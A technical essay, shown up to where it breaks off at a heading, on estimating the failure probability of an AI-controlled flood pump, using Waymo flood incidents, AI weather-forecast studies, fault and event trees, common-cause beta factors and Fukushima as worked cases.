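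A final remedy would have to change that second number. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required an amended filing to describe it. It is unclear whether Waymo has submitted one. Waymo did file a description of its remedy for a separate recall over motorway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists software that recognises the zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

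Making the cars more cautious can also make them stop when they don't need to. In early May a Waymo car in Austin stopped for water on the road and blocked traffic, while witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). An estimate for the hazard should therefore include both how often cars enter water that is too deep and how often they refuse water shallow enough to cross, because a change that reduces the first kind of failure can easily increase the second.

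The interim limits failed to keep cars out of the water in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. Its weather monitoring also uses other inputs, but evidently these did not lead it to stop the service in time either. One car needed recovery, and "a handful" of others got stuck for a while.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a car that got stuck three times during a commute that took two and a half hours instead of 20 minutes. The first time, it pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, so the fallback led into the hazard. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at what she described as normal speed. If she was right, the car had not detected the water, which is a different failure from the one in the recall. The third time, on a road under a bridge,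 it took the lane with more water although traffic was moving in the other lane.

Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main. Limits that depend on the weather do not protect against such a flood. Within days, the company had paused service in six southern cities, some because of flooding and others because of forecasts.

KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Waymo paused its service there because of an official flash flood warning in the week after the December 2025 blackout. On 18 November 2026, the company had monitored a storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city centre received 58.7 millimetres of rain, nearly the average for all of November.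 Waymo suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., but Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five cars stuck in flooded streets. One had stopped in the lane with the least water and blocked the other traffic.

Another passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before remote staff got her car into the right-hand lane. Knudsen also described staff manually reversing her car. Waymo had previously described its remote staff as advisers who do not drive, so it is unclear how directly they controlled these cars.

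Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). The company still relied on withdrawing its cars, which suggests that it did not yet trust them in floods, though a pause could be sensible even with a good remedy.

None of this gives the probability that a car fails when it meets dangerous water. The count of known failures is incomplete, and the number of times a car met dangerous water is missing. Waymo's own logs might not supply that number, since a car that fails to detect water does not record the encounter.

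None of these events involved a fixed installation, so applying them to a pumping station or a floodgate is an inference. It seems safe to infer that identical software will share its faults wherever it runs, and that a limit triggered by a warning is only as reliable as the warning. But a pumping station's controller reads a level sensor and does not have to judge the depth of a puddle from a moving car, so its failure rate could be much lower. The station also cannot use Waymo's interim remedy of taking its cars off the road in a storm, because the pumps have to run.

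### Forecasts of weather beyond the record

The underpass controller also depends on a rain forecast, and forecasts increasingly come from AI models. A physics-based weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while an AI weather model learns from several decades of past weather. Researchers disagree about how AI models perform when the weather exceeds anything in those decades, even though they have far more data for studying this than any pump operator has.

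Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, almost exactly the models' training period, for each grid cell on land and each calendar month. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

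Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all the weather of 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in their training data. They also found that the AI models tended to miss the same events, so checking one AI forecast against another protects an operator less than two independent forecasts would.

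Two papers from October 2026 dispute the conclusion about extrapolation. All the AI models in that study were deterministic, meaning that they issue a single forecast, and such models typically learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature could be anything from 36 to 42 degrees, with an average of 39. The best single forecast by that standard is 39, but if someone later picks out only the days that reached 42, the forecast will be three degrees too low on all of them. The more extreme the days they pick, the larger the shortfall. An error that grows with the size of the record therefore doesn't prove that a model has a ceiling. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which can include the extreme.

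Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and HRES still performed better. When they shifted all the forecasts up or down to allow for models whose forecasts are too mild, HRES was again better at separating record from non-record weather.

The October papers avoid the problem by testing probabilistic models, which produce a set of possible forecasts (an ensemble) from which users can read a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. It covers only heat, over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherGen's score for predicting whether a heat record would be broken was 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's,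 and WeatherNext 2's was 24% better.

Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's range to 9% to 16%. A forecaster worried about such misses could therefore get most of the benefit without changing to AI, although the AI ensembles still did better on the broader scores.

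*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, again over land in 2022. It compared them with the physics-based ensemble, using a score that combines the probability and severity of records. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. For wind, three scored 16% to 19% better, but the fourth, a small version of a model called GenCast, scored 29% worse.

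For heat, the advantage grew to between 55% and 62% at a threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record, where a model with a ceiling should do badly. This evidence is thin because only 28 cases passed that threshold, and neighbouring cells may have belonged to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times too often, which made it easy to beat. Much of the AI models' advantage came from fewer false alarms, and on the 28 cases WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse by another score.

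Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the older comparison of deterministic models for 2020, on a coarser grid. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of judging the main AI models against one reconstruction of the actual weather and HRES against another. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged all the models against the first reconstruction, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records, but HRES had smaller errors when they used the second. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reconstruction. So the case for a general ceiling has weakened considerably for temperature, but less for wind. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic models as well.

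None of the three studies covers rain, which matters most to the underpass. Zhang and colleagues left it out because the rainfall data had large regional biases. They cite a case study in which GraphCast predicted the unprecedented Dubai rainfall of 2024 well, but that was one event. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) covers rain, but compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a physics-based model. GraphCast and Fuxi generally scored about the same on extreme rain, with GraphCast ahead on monthly records. An engineer could reasonably use an AI ensemble to predict when the controller's cabinet will overheat, but would need separate evidence before relying on one to predict a cloudburst.

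### Floods larger than any in the training data

Predicting how much rainwater will reach the sump is similar to what learned models of river flow do for whole catchments. Some events also fall outside these models' training data.

*High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reports a favourable result. An LSTM is a neural network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. The researchers trained theirs on rainfall and river flow at 15-minute intervals, mostly from periods with little rain, and then used it to predict the flood from Hurricane Harvey. It extrapolated well and handled heavy rain better than a physics-based model, though neither was extensively tuned. The result depended on choosing suitable rain gauges and regularisation, a technique that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Someone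 preparing for the next hurricane has to make those choices before it arrives, and a single storm is not enough to estimate how often they would be right.

The structure of an LSTM gives a reason for caution. Each memory value that a standard LSTM passes on, $h_i$, lies between −1 and 1. If the last layer multiplies these values by fixed weights $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$, the predicted flow cannot exceed

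$$b + \sum_i |w_i|$$

however much rain falls. This limit may be far above any realistic flood, or it may not. An engineer can calculate it from the trained weights in a few minutes, and can also feed the model increasingly heavy invented rain to see where its output stops rising, which may happen well below the theoretical limit.

Published tests on "extreme" flows can be less demanding than they sound. *HydroFusion-LMF* (2025) presents a learned model of daily river flow that predicted peaks better than three other learned models, with an average timing error of 0.85 days against 1.3 to 1.7 for the others. But it counts the highest tenth of flows as "extreme", which is about 36 days in an average year. The researchers acknowledge that events in the top hundredth remain scarce. They also warn that the model does not enforce conservation of water, so its corrections could be physically implausible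 outside the range of its data. A score on the 36 highest-flow days of a year is weak evidence for an underpass that has to cope with the worst hour in thirty years.

### Testing the controller under the hazard

Engineers can use general evidence about learned systems to decide what to look for, but they have to test a particular controller to estimate its failure probability. Several kinds of test are available, although none covers everything.

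The most direct is to replay recorded storms. The engineer takes the rain and forecasts from past storms that the makers did not use for training, feeds them to the controller, and checks whether the road would have stayed dry. There is a trap in this. The recorded water level reflects what the old pumps did that night, so if the new controller starts pumping earlier, the recording no longer matches what would have happened. The engineer should therefore replay the inflow and calculate the level step by step:

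new volume in the sump = old volume + inflow − water pumped out

The main limitation of replay is that it contains only storms that have already happened.

In simulation, the engineer can go further and make the rain 50% heavier, send two cloudbursts an hour apart, or let the canal rise until the pumps work against it. Simulators can be good enough for this kind of work. Encouragingly, the InnoCube satellite's controller learned entirely in simulation and then worked in orbit. But a simulator that leaves out branches in the outlet will never show a failure caused by branches. If the makers trained the controller in the same simulator, it may also have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and further tests there would not reveal this, so it helps to test in a second simulator built by somebody else.

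In fault injection, the engineer deliberately breaks something and watches the result. The engineer might freeze the level reading, make it drift slowly downwards as the readings at Taum Sauk did, delay the forecast by an hour, or make the power dip for two seconds. These faults should be injected during a replayed or simulated storm, because a frozen reading may have no effect on a dry day. The engineer should also record whether anyone would have noticed the fault, since the technician at the underpass learns of trouble only through the controller.

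Fault injection shows what happens if the sensor has silted up, but not how often it does so in a storm. To get $P(A \mid H)$, the engineer weights each result by the share of storms in which that condition occurs:

$$P(A \mid H) = \sum_i P(s_i \mid H)\,P(A \mid s_i, H)$$

where $s_i$ stands for one state of the inputs. With invented figures for the underpass:

| State of the inputs | Share of storms | Controller fails in | Contribution |
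|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 85% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Forecast missing | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| Level sensor silted up | 5% | 60% | 3.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.35% |

A test with clean inputs would have given a failure rate of 1%. More than two-thirds of the actual rate comes from a condition present in one storm in twenty, so a better sensor mount might reduce failures more than a better model would.

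The shares in the second column are often the weakest part of the estimate. Wiesbrock proposes a systematic way to set them out. The engineer lists the conditions within the system's operating limits, such as weather, season and obstacles, and gives each a probability. The engineer then describes how some conditions affect others, for example how the season changes the chance of snow. An algorithm combines these entries into one probability model, from which a computer can draw test cases in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains that must detect obstacles on the track.

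If the engineer applied this method to a whole year at the underpass, nearly all the test cases would be dry days. To estimate the failure rate in storms, the engineer should draw cases only from storms, still in realistic proportions. The method also makes assumptions explicit, but they may still be wrong. If nobody knows how often silt and a lost forecast occur together, the model will contain a guess, and the engineer should rerun the calculation with a less favourable one.

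### How many storms are enough

Suppose the controller has come through $n$ storms without a failure. Its failure probability $p$ could still be above zero, because a controller that fails in one storm out of fifty will often survive ten in a row. If the storms are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is $(1-p)^n$. A conventional upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

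$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper confidence bound and works well once $n$ is above about 20.

| Storms without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Time needed at five storms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2 years |
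| 60 | 5% | 12 years |
| 300 | 1% | 60 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 years |

The record can rule out failure probabilities above the bound, but the actual probability could be much lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it. One failure in 60 storms raises the bound to nearly 8%, and bringing it back down to 5% would take 93 storms in total, including the first 60, without a second failure.

The rule requires independent trials, so an operator with sixty identical stations cannot get the 60 trials from a single night. The stations run the same model, probably receive the same forecast, and get much the same rain. If this type of storm makes the model fail at one station, it may do so at every station. For such a shared fault, the night counts as one trial, and the formula with $n = 1$ gives an upper bound of 95%, which is almost uninformative.

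A single storm still provides evidence about local faults, such as silt on one sensor or a worn relay, provided that they occur independently. The engineer can therefore estimate local and shared faults separately. If sixty stations come through ten storms without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5% for local faults, based on 600 trials, and 26% for faults shared by all stations, based on ten. Only the second bound applies to a night when every underpass in the city floods. The weather studies have the same difficulty, because heat records in neighbouring cells are not independent. The five cars stuck in San Francisco on 18 November are not independent cases either, because they were all stuck in the same storm.

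Simulating storms is quick, so 3,000 runs without a failure may take an afternoon. They support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in the simulator, if the runs are independent draws from a realistic range of storms. Three thousand slightly altered copies of thirty recorded storms are closer to thirty trials. No number of runs can reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out, so the engineer still needs real storms to check that the simulated water behaves like the water in the sump.

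The count also applies only to the version of the system that went through the storms. When the makers retrain the controller, its weights change, so a clean record from the old version no longer sets a strict bound on how often the new one fails. The engineer can repeat the replays and simulations overnight, but not the real storms. A record of sixty ordinary storms also doesn't set a bound for a storm twice as heavy as any of them.

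If the present version of the underpass controller has operated through twelve real storms without failing, that experience alone gives an upper bound of 22% on its chance of failure per storm. A supplier who claims 0.1% may be right, but the claim depends almost entirely on simulation and on the shares in the weighting table, and the engineer should ask to see both.

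## Calculating the combined risk

The engineer can use the controller's failure probability in storms to work out how often the underpass will flood. The station's figures below are invented, but the steps are the same with real ones. "Flood" means that the pumps stop and water fills the dip, which is deep enough to drown a driver. A few centimetres of water on the road while the pumps catch up does not count. The calculation includes the float switch as the only backup, because the technician depends on an alarm from the controller and may arrive too late even if the alarm works.

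### An event tree for a severe storm

An event tree starts from a single event, in this case a severe storm, and branches wherever a protection can work or fail. Multiplying the frequency of the storm by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

Severe storms come once in ten years on average. Suppose the station's records, which mostly cover mild weather, show that the controller fails on one demand in 1,000 and the float switch on one in 100. If the engineer uses these figures and treats the failures as independent, the engineer will calculate that the underpass floods 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years.

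In a severe storm, however, the controller fails with probability 0.05. Its misjudgements, lost forecasts and silted sensors came to 4.35% in the earlier weighting table, and water in the electrical cabinet adds about 1%. If the controller fails in such a storm, the probability that the float switch also fails is 0.2.

| Path through the tree | Outcome | Times a year, ordinary figures | Times a year, storm figures |
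|---|---|---|---|
| Controller works | Dry | 0.0999 | 0.095 |
| Controller fails, float switch works | Dry | 0.000099 | 0.004 |
| Both fail | Flood | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The storm figures give a rate of one flood in a thousand years, which is a thousand times the rate from the ordinary figures. The AI controller accounts for a factor of 50 and the float switch for a factor of 20, so correcting only the controller's failure rate would still leave the estimate 20 times too low.

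### A fault tree for the shared cabinet

A fault tree can explain, as the event tree does not, why a float switch that normally fails once in 100 demands would fail once in five here. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with "and" if they must all happen to cause the outcome, and with "or" if any one of them is enough.

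At the underpass, both protections fail if water gets into the cabinet, *or* if the controller fails for some other reason *and* the float switch fails too. Each is a minimal cut set, a combination of failures that causes the top event but would not do so if any were missing.

| Minimal cut set | Probability in a severe storm |
|---|---|
| Water in the cabinet | 0.01 |
| Controller fails for another reason, and so does the float switch | 0.0435 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0004 |
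| Total | 0.0104 |

Nearly all of the 0.2 comes from the wet cabinet, which causes about a fifth of the controller's failures in severe storms and always disables the float switch as well. The float switch itself is no less reliable than before.

To keep the arithmetic short, the tree leaves out other needs shared by both devices and listed in the station's dependency table, such as mains power and a clear outlet. Each would add another single-item cut set. If the power failed in one severe storm in twenty, that alone would flood the underpass 0.005 times a year, five times the total so far, so a real assessment would have to include power cuts.

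Large fault trees have so many cut sets that analysts usually discard those with many items or a low probability, as Björkman explains in *Digital Automation System Reliability Analysis*, a survey of methods for digital controls. They should use the storm probabilities when deciding which to discard, because on the ordinary figures, the combined failure of the controller and float switch has a probability of 0.00001 and might fall below the cut-off.

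Minimal cut sets also suit what Björkman calls a monotone system, in which repairing a component never makes matters worse. The station is monotone in a storm, but after a petrol spill a working float switch adds to the danger by starting the pumps, so the spill needs a separate fault tree.

Björkman's main criticism is that fault trees handle time badly, which matters for digital controls because their output can depend on earlier events. A controller that fails early in the storm, when the sump is nearly empty, leaves more time to respond than one that fails at the peak, but a fault tree represents both simply as failures. The engineer can account for this by simulating the water level for different failure times.

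### Fragility curves and deeper water

The 1% chance of water in the cabinet is an average over all severe storms. The water barely reaches the cabinet in most of them, but it may cover the lowest terminals in the worst. A fragility curve gives the probability of failure at each intensity of a hazard. Here, the intensity is the depth of water around the cabinet while the pumps are still running.

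Engineers often use a curve with two parameters. The median $m$ is the depth at which the cabinet has an even chance of failing, and $\sigma$ sets how gradually the probability rises with depth $d$:

$$P(\text{cabinet fails} \mid d) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(d/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With $m$ = 20 cm and $\sigma$ = 0.42, the cabinet fails with probability 0.0005 at 5 cm, 0.05 at 10 cm, 0.5 at 20 cm and 0.95 at 40 cm.

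The engineer then sorts the severe storms by depth, adds the 0.0004 for joint failures that do not involve the cabinet, and rounds:

| Typical depth at the cabinet | Storms a year | Probability that both protections fail | Floods a year | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 9% |
| 10 cm | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.00045 | 43% |
| 20 cm | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00050 | 48% |
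| Total | 0.1 | | 0.00104 | 100% |

The total agrees with the fault tree. The table also shows that nearly half the risk comes from the deepest 1% of storms, and less than a tenth from the shallowest 90%. Using the average depth of 5.6 cm would have given only about 0.00017 floods a year, because failures rise much faster than depth.

The most important row is also the least certain. Few places have rain records long enough to show how often a once-in-a-thousand-years storm comes. If such storms came 0.002 times a year instead of 0.001, the total would rise by half. The depth also depends on the canal, because the pumps move less water when it is full. In their review, *Harnessing data-driven methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*, Ferrario, Sanò and colleagues (2026) point out that hazards arriving together can do substantially more harm than the sum of their separate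 effects. The engineer should therefore estimate how often heavy rain and a full canal coincide, rather than multiply their separate frequencies.

The controller can have a fragility curve too, with rainfall as the intensity. The engineer simulates many storms at each intensity and counts the failures. However, testing only a few intensities and fitting a smooth curve through them is risky. A cabinet is more likely to fail in deeper water, but a learned controller might cope with an extreme storm and fail in a moderate one unlike anything in its training data.

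### The beta-factor model

The engineer can foresee a shared cause such as a flooded cabinet and include it in the tree. Other shared causes are harder to foresee, such as a bad batch of switches or a technician who mounts two of them too high. For identical devices, the beta-factor model accounts for these causes with one number, *beta* ($\beta$), which is the fraction of a device's failures whose cause also disables its twin.

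If each device fails with probability $Q$, the pair fails with probability

$$Q_{\text{pair}} \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2$$

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. Suppose the owner of the station adds a second, identical float switch. If each switch fails with probability 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, both fail with probability 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.0001. Shared causes make up more than nine-tenths of the total, so making each switch less likely to fail on its own would barely reduce the probability that both fail.

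The second switch would also reduce the station's flood risk only slightly, from about 0.00104 to 0.00100 a year, because both switches depend on the cabinet.

Engineers should not use beta to cover shared equipment that they know about. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a field study of conventional automation in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, describes several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. The failures at first looked like a typical common-cause event, but investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves and that air had probably stayed in its lines after a recent overhaul. Hauge and colleagues advise modelling such a unit as a separate source of failure. Beta also usually leaves out cascades, in which one failure creates the conditions for the next. At the underpass, a cascade would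 occur if weak pumps let water into the cabinet.

### Where beta values come from

Some beta values come from maintenance records. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and sorted the dangerous failures into independent and shared ones. They recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas the industry's handbook gave 5% to 7%. For a pair of shutdown valves that each fail with probability 0.01, replacing the handbook's 5% with their 12% raises the probability that both fail from 0.0006 to 0.0013.

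These values are still rough. For the same type of equipment, some installations had no shared failures and others had a great many. The highest value, for fire dampers, is based on only 44 failures. The study also leaves out logic units, the part of a safety system most like an AI controller, because the way they were labelled at the installations did not allow them to be counted.

The US nuclear industry has a longer record, and its database divides failures by cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers pairs of motor-driven pumps that failed to start. About 1.1% of all failure events disabled both pumps, but among failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature, the share was 3.5%. A beta estimated from all kinds of failures is therefore probably too low for a flood. These percentages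 are shares of events, while beta is a share of failed devices, so they cannot be substituted for beta directly. But if beta for the two float switches rose in the same proportion, from 0.1 to 0.32, the probability that both fail would triple to about 0.0033.

The database recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the estimates harder. Counting the events also takes judgement. Several people check each one, but analysts can still interpret the same event differently, as Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) acknowledge in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*.

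Beta values for hardware may be far too low for software, because copies of a program share every fault. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) estimated beta for eight identical processors that determine when to shut down a nuclear reactor. The processors run conventional software and work in four pairs, each with its own sensors.

| Group | Beta for hardware | Beta for software |
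|---|---|---|
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| A pair that shares sensors | 0.123 | 0.568 |

Each processor belongs to both groups, so the model adds that processor's two software values. As a result, only 0.3% of a processor's software failures are independent of the other processors.

Shorthill and colleagues based the software values on a checklist adapted from one for hardware, not on failure data. They graded the system on eight questions, such as how different the copies are and how many inputs they share, and converted the grades into a beta. The hardware checklist had a maximum beta of 0.3, which they raised to 0.999. The difference between 0.429 and 0.568 comes from one grade on the question about shared inputs. Other checklists have worse problems. Shorthill and colleagues criticise an older one that multiplies 19 scores, so a single strong defence can give a low beta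 even when the other 18 are almost worthless.

None of these sources gives a beta for learned systems. But if two copies of one model receive the same readings, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, beta is 1 for the model's own errors. A second copy then protects only against faults in the computer running the model. Two differently trained models might do better, but the engineer should not assume that they are independent, because several AI weather models tended to miss the same record-breaking events.

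### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake damaged the lines that supplied electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed wrecked much of the safety equipment on the site. NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), a summary of the official international report, attributes the loss of both outside and on-site power to the combination of the earthquake and the tsunami. The accident involved conventional equipment and no machine-learning system.

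The plant had emergency diesel generators for this situation, with batteries as a further backup. But the generator room was closer to sea level than those at other Japanese plants. Law in Action's *Unthinkable* quotes Pal Vincze of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as saying of the generators, "They were drowned." The batteries had limited capacity, and the water reached some of them too. According to a summary carried by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, the IAEA's report found that the generators, battery rooms and switchgear (the equipment that distributes the power) all lacked protection against a tsunami.

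Beta values from routine tests don't account for floods. Suppose two generators each fail to start once in 100 attempts, with a beta of 0.05. The beta-factor model gives a probability of about 0.0006 that both fail. If they stand in the same low room and the sea floods it, the probability is close to 1. The calculation must therefore include the flood as a separate event, with a frequency for each water level and a fragility for everything the water can reach.

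The frequency would have been difficult to estimate, but the operator, TEPCO, had a warning. ICSF reports that TEPCO took no interim measures after new estimates indicated a higher tsunami, and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly. It links such gaps partly to a long-standing belief in Japan that the plants' technical design was robust enough.

A probabilistic assessment of external floods at a nuclear plant now follows much the same steps as the underpass calculation. Analysts estimate how often water reaches each height, how likely doors, seals, pumps and generators are to fail at that height, and how likely the remaining equipment is to keep the reactor cool. In 2012, however, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the country's plants to recalculate their flood hazards by current methods, most of the resulting studies tested a plant against a calculated worst-case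 flood without estimating the yearly frequency of flooding.

The risk of an accident that affects several reactors at once remains difficult to calculate. Ma and colleagues explain that the US values for common-cause failure come from failures within a single reactor unit. Some analysts consider these values too pessimistic for failures across units, because equipment in different units has less in common. Idaho National Laboratory plans a limited study of emergency generators, service-water pumps and strainers across whole sites. The analysts are probably right about worn parts and maintenance errors. But a flood can reach every unit on a low-lying site, so a low value based on everyday failures should not replace a separate calculation of the flood risk.

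### Bayesian networks and SafeML

The fault tree gives one probability for all severe storms, but operators learn more as a storm goes on. A Bayesian network lets them update the estimate. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow for a direct influence, such as the effect of silt on the level sensor. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each state of its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading to it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete combination:

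$$P(V_1, \ldots, V_n) = \prod_i P(V_i \mid \text{parents of } V_i)$$

At the underpass, the probability of a wet cabinet in a severe storm is 1%. If the operator learns that the controller has failed, that probability rises to about 19%, because a wet cabinet is one of the few possible causes. If a camera then shows that silt covers the level sensor, the probability drops below 2%, because the silt is enough to explain the failure. The chance that the float switch fails too drops from about 20% to under 3%. Ferrario and colleagues consider such networks particularly useful where data are scarce but experts understand the causes, as is true of most assessments of coupled risk.

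Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) added a learned system to such a network in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*. They simulated a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML checks whether it should be trusted.

SafeML compares the colours in a new image with those in the training images of the sign that the network predicted. It measures the difference separately for red, green and blue, and estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. The paper's formula flags the image as unfamiliar if that probability is 1% or less for any colour. The Bayesian network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors, and calculates a probability for each of six states,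 from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The last of these calls for a simpler driving mode.

Without SafeML, the risk model treated the sign reader's output as correct. When the reader had misread a sign and the vehicle was driving too fast, "fully safe" could still be the most likely state, with a probability of 42%. When SafeML gave a warning, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state at 54%, although speed and distance looked normal. The experiment shows that doubt about a learned component can change the assessment of the whole system before any other instrument detects a problem.

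But the 54% depends on the probabilities that the researchers built into the network, and the paper does not derive these from observed failures, so the figure is not a measured failure rate. The researchers also concentrated on images that the neural network had misread. SafeML flagged some correctly read images too, but the paper gives no overall false alarm rate and mentions missed failures without counting them. They did not test real vehicles or any physical hazard, such as smoke or flood water.

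These missing rates strongly affect how many flags are genuine. Suppose a similar detector watched the pump controller, flagged 90% of its failures and raised a false alarm in 10% of the storms that the controller handled well. Since the controller fails in 5% of severe storms, the detector would correctly flag a failure in 4.5% of severe storms and raise a false alarm in 9.5%. About a third of its flags would be genuine. If it raised a false alarm in 1% of the storms that the controller handled well, more than four-fifths of its flags would be genuine.

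### Whether to give an AI's failure a probability

All these methods need a probability that the AI fails, and some engineers consider any such number false precision. Software fails through design faults instead of wear, as Khlaaf points out, and Thieme and colleagues note that it has no failure rate that changes with age. According to Shorthill and colleagues, the main international standard for safety-related control systems, IEC 61508, gives priority to measures that prevent or control software faults over estimates of how often they occur. Their own paper illustrates the danger of false precision by giving the software failure probability of each processor to four digits, as 0.0001871. That figure comes from a method that relies partly on models of human error, not from a count of failures.

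The objection is right that a numerical estimate can look more precise than it is, but leaving the number out does not avoid this problem. Thieme and colleagues observe that many risk analyses overlook software or assume that it never fails. Either choice treats the probability of software failure as exactly zero, which is more precise than any estimate and harder to defend. For a design fault, analysts can use the probability of the conditions that trigger it.

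The engineer can give a range and check whether the decision changes within it. Suppose the owner of the underpass can afford one improvement. Raising the cabinet would make water in it 100 times less likely, and a better controller would fail a tenth as often. The table shows the floods per year under three sets of assumptions:

| Assumptions for a severe storm | No change | Raise the cabinet | Better controller |
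|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.00104 | 0.00005 | 0.00100 |
| Controller fails in 30% of storms, cabinet gets wet in 0.3% | 0.00060 | 0.00030 | 0.00033 |
| The same, and float switch fails in 5% | 0.00180 | 0.00150 | 0.00045 |

On the original figures, raising the cabinet is clearly better. It remains slightly better even if the controller fails about seven times as often as the engineer thought and the cabinet floods less than a third as often. The frequency of severe storms doesn't affect the ranking because it multiplies every entry in the table equally.

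The ranking changes only in the last row, where the float switch is also five times worse than recorded. So before spending money, the owner should find out how reliable the switch is in a storm, which is much easier than testing the controller.

Ranges help less when the assessment has to meet a fixed limit, such as one flood in 10,000 years. After twelve storms without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 22% per storm under the rule for clean records, so the combined risk may be above or below the limit. The objection is a strong one in that case. The engineer can collect more evidence or change the design so that it meets the limit even at the unfavourable end of the range. The next case is the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands, whose operators have had to meet such a limit.

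## A real assessment: the Maeslant storm surge barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from North Sea storm surges. About two million people live in the area it protects. It stands in the New Waterway, the canal between the port and the sea, and has two floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high. In ordinary weather the gates lie in docks on opposite banks and ships pass between them. The barrier runs on conventional automation, but its history is useful to anyone assessing a learned system, because engineers have tried for more than twenty years to establish the barrier's probability of failure on demand and still disagree.

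### How the barrier closes

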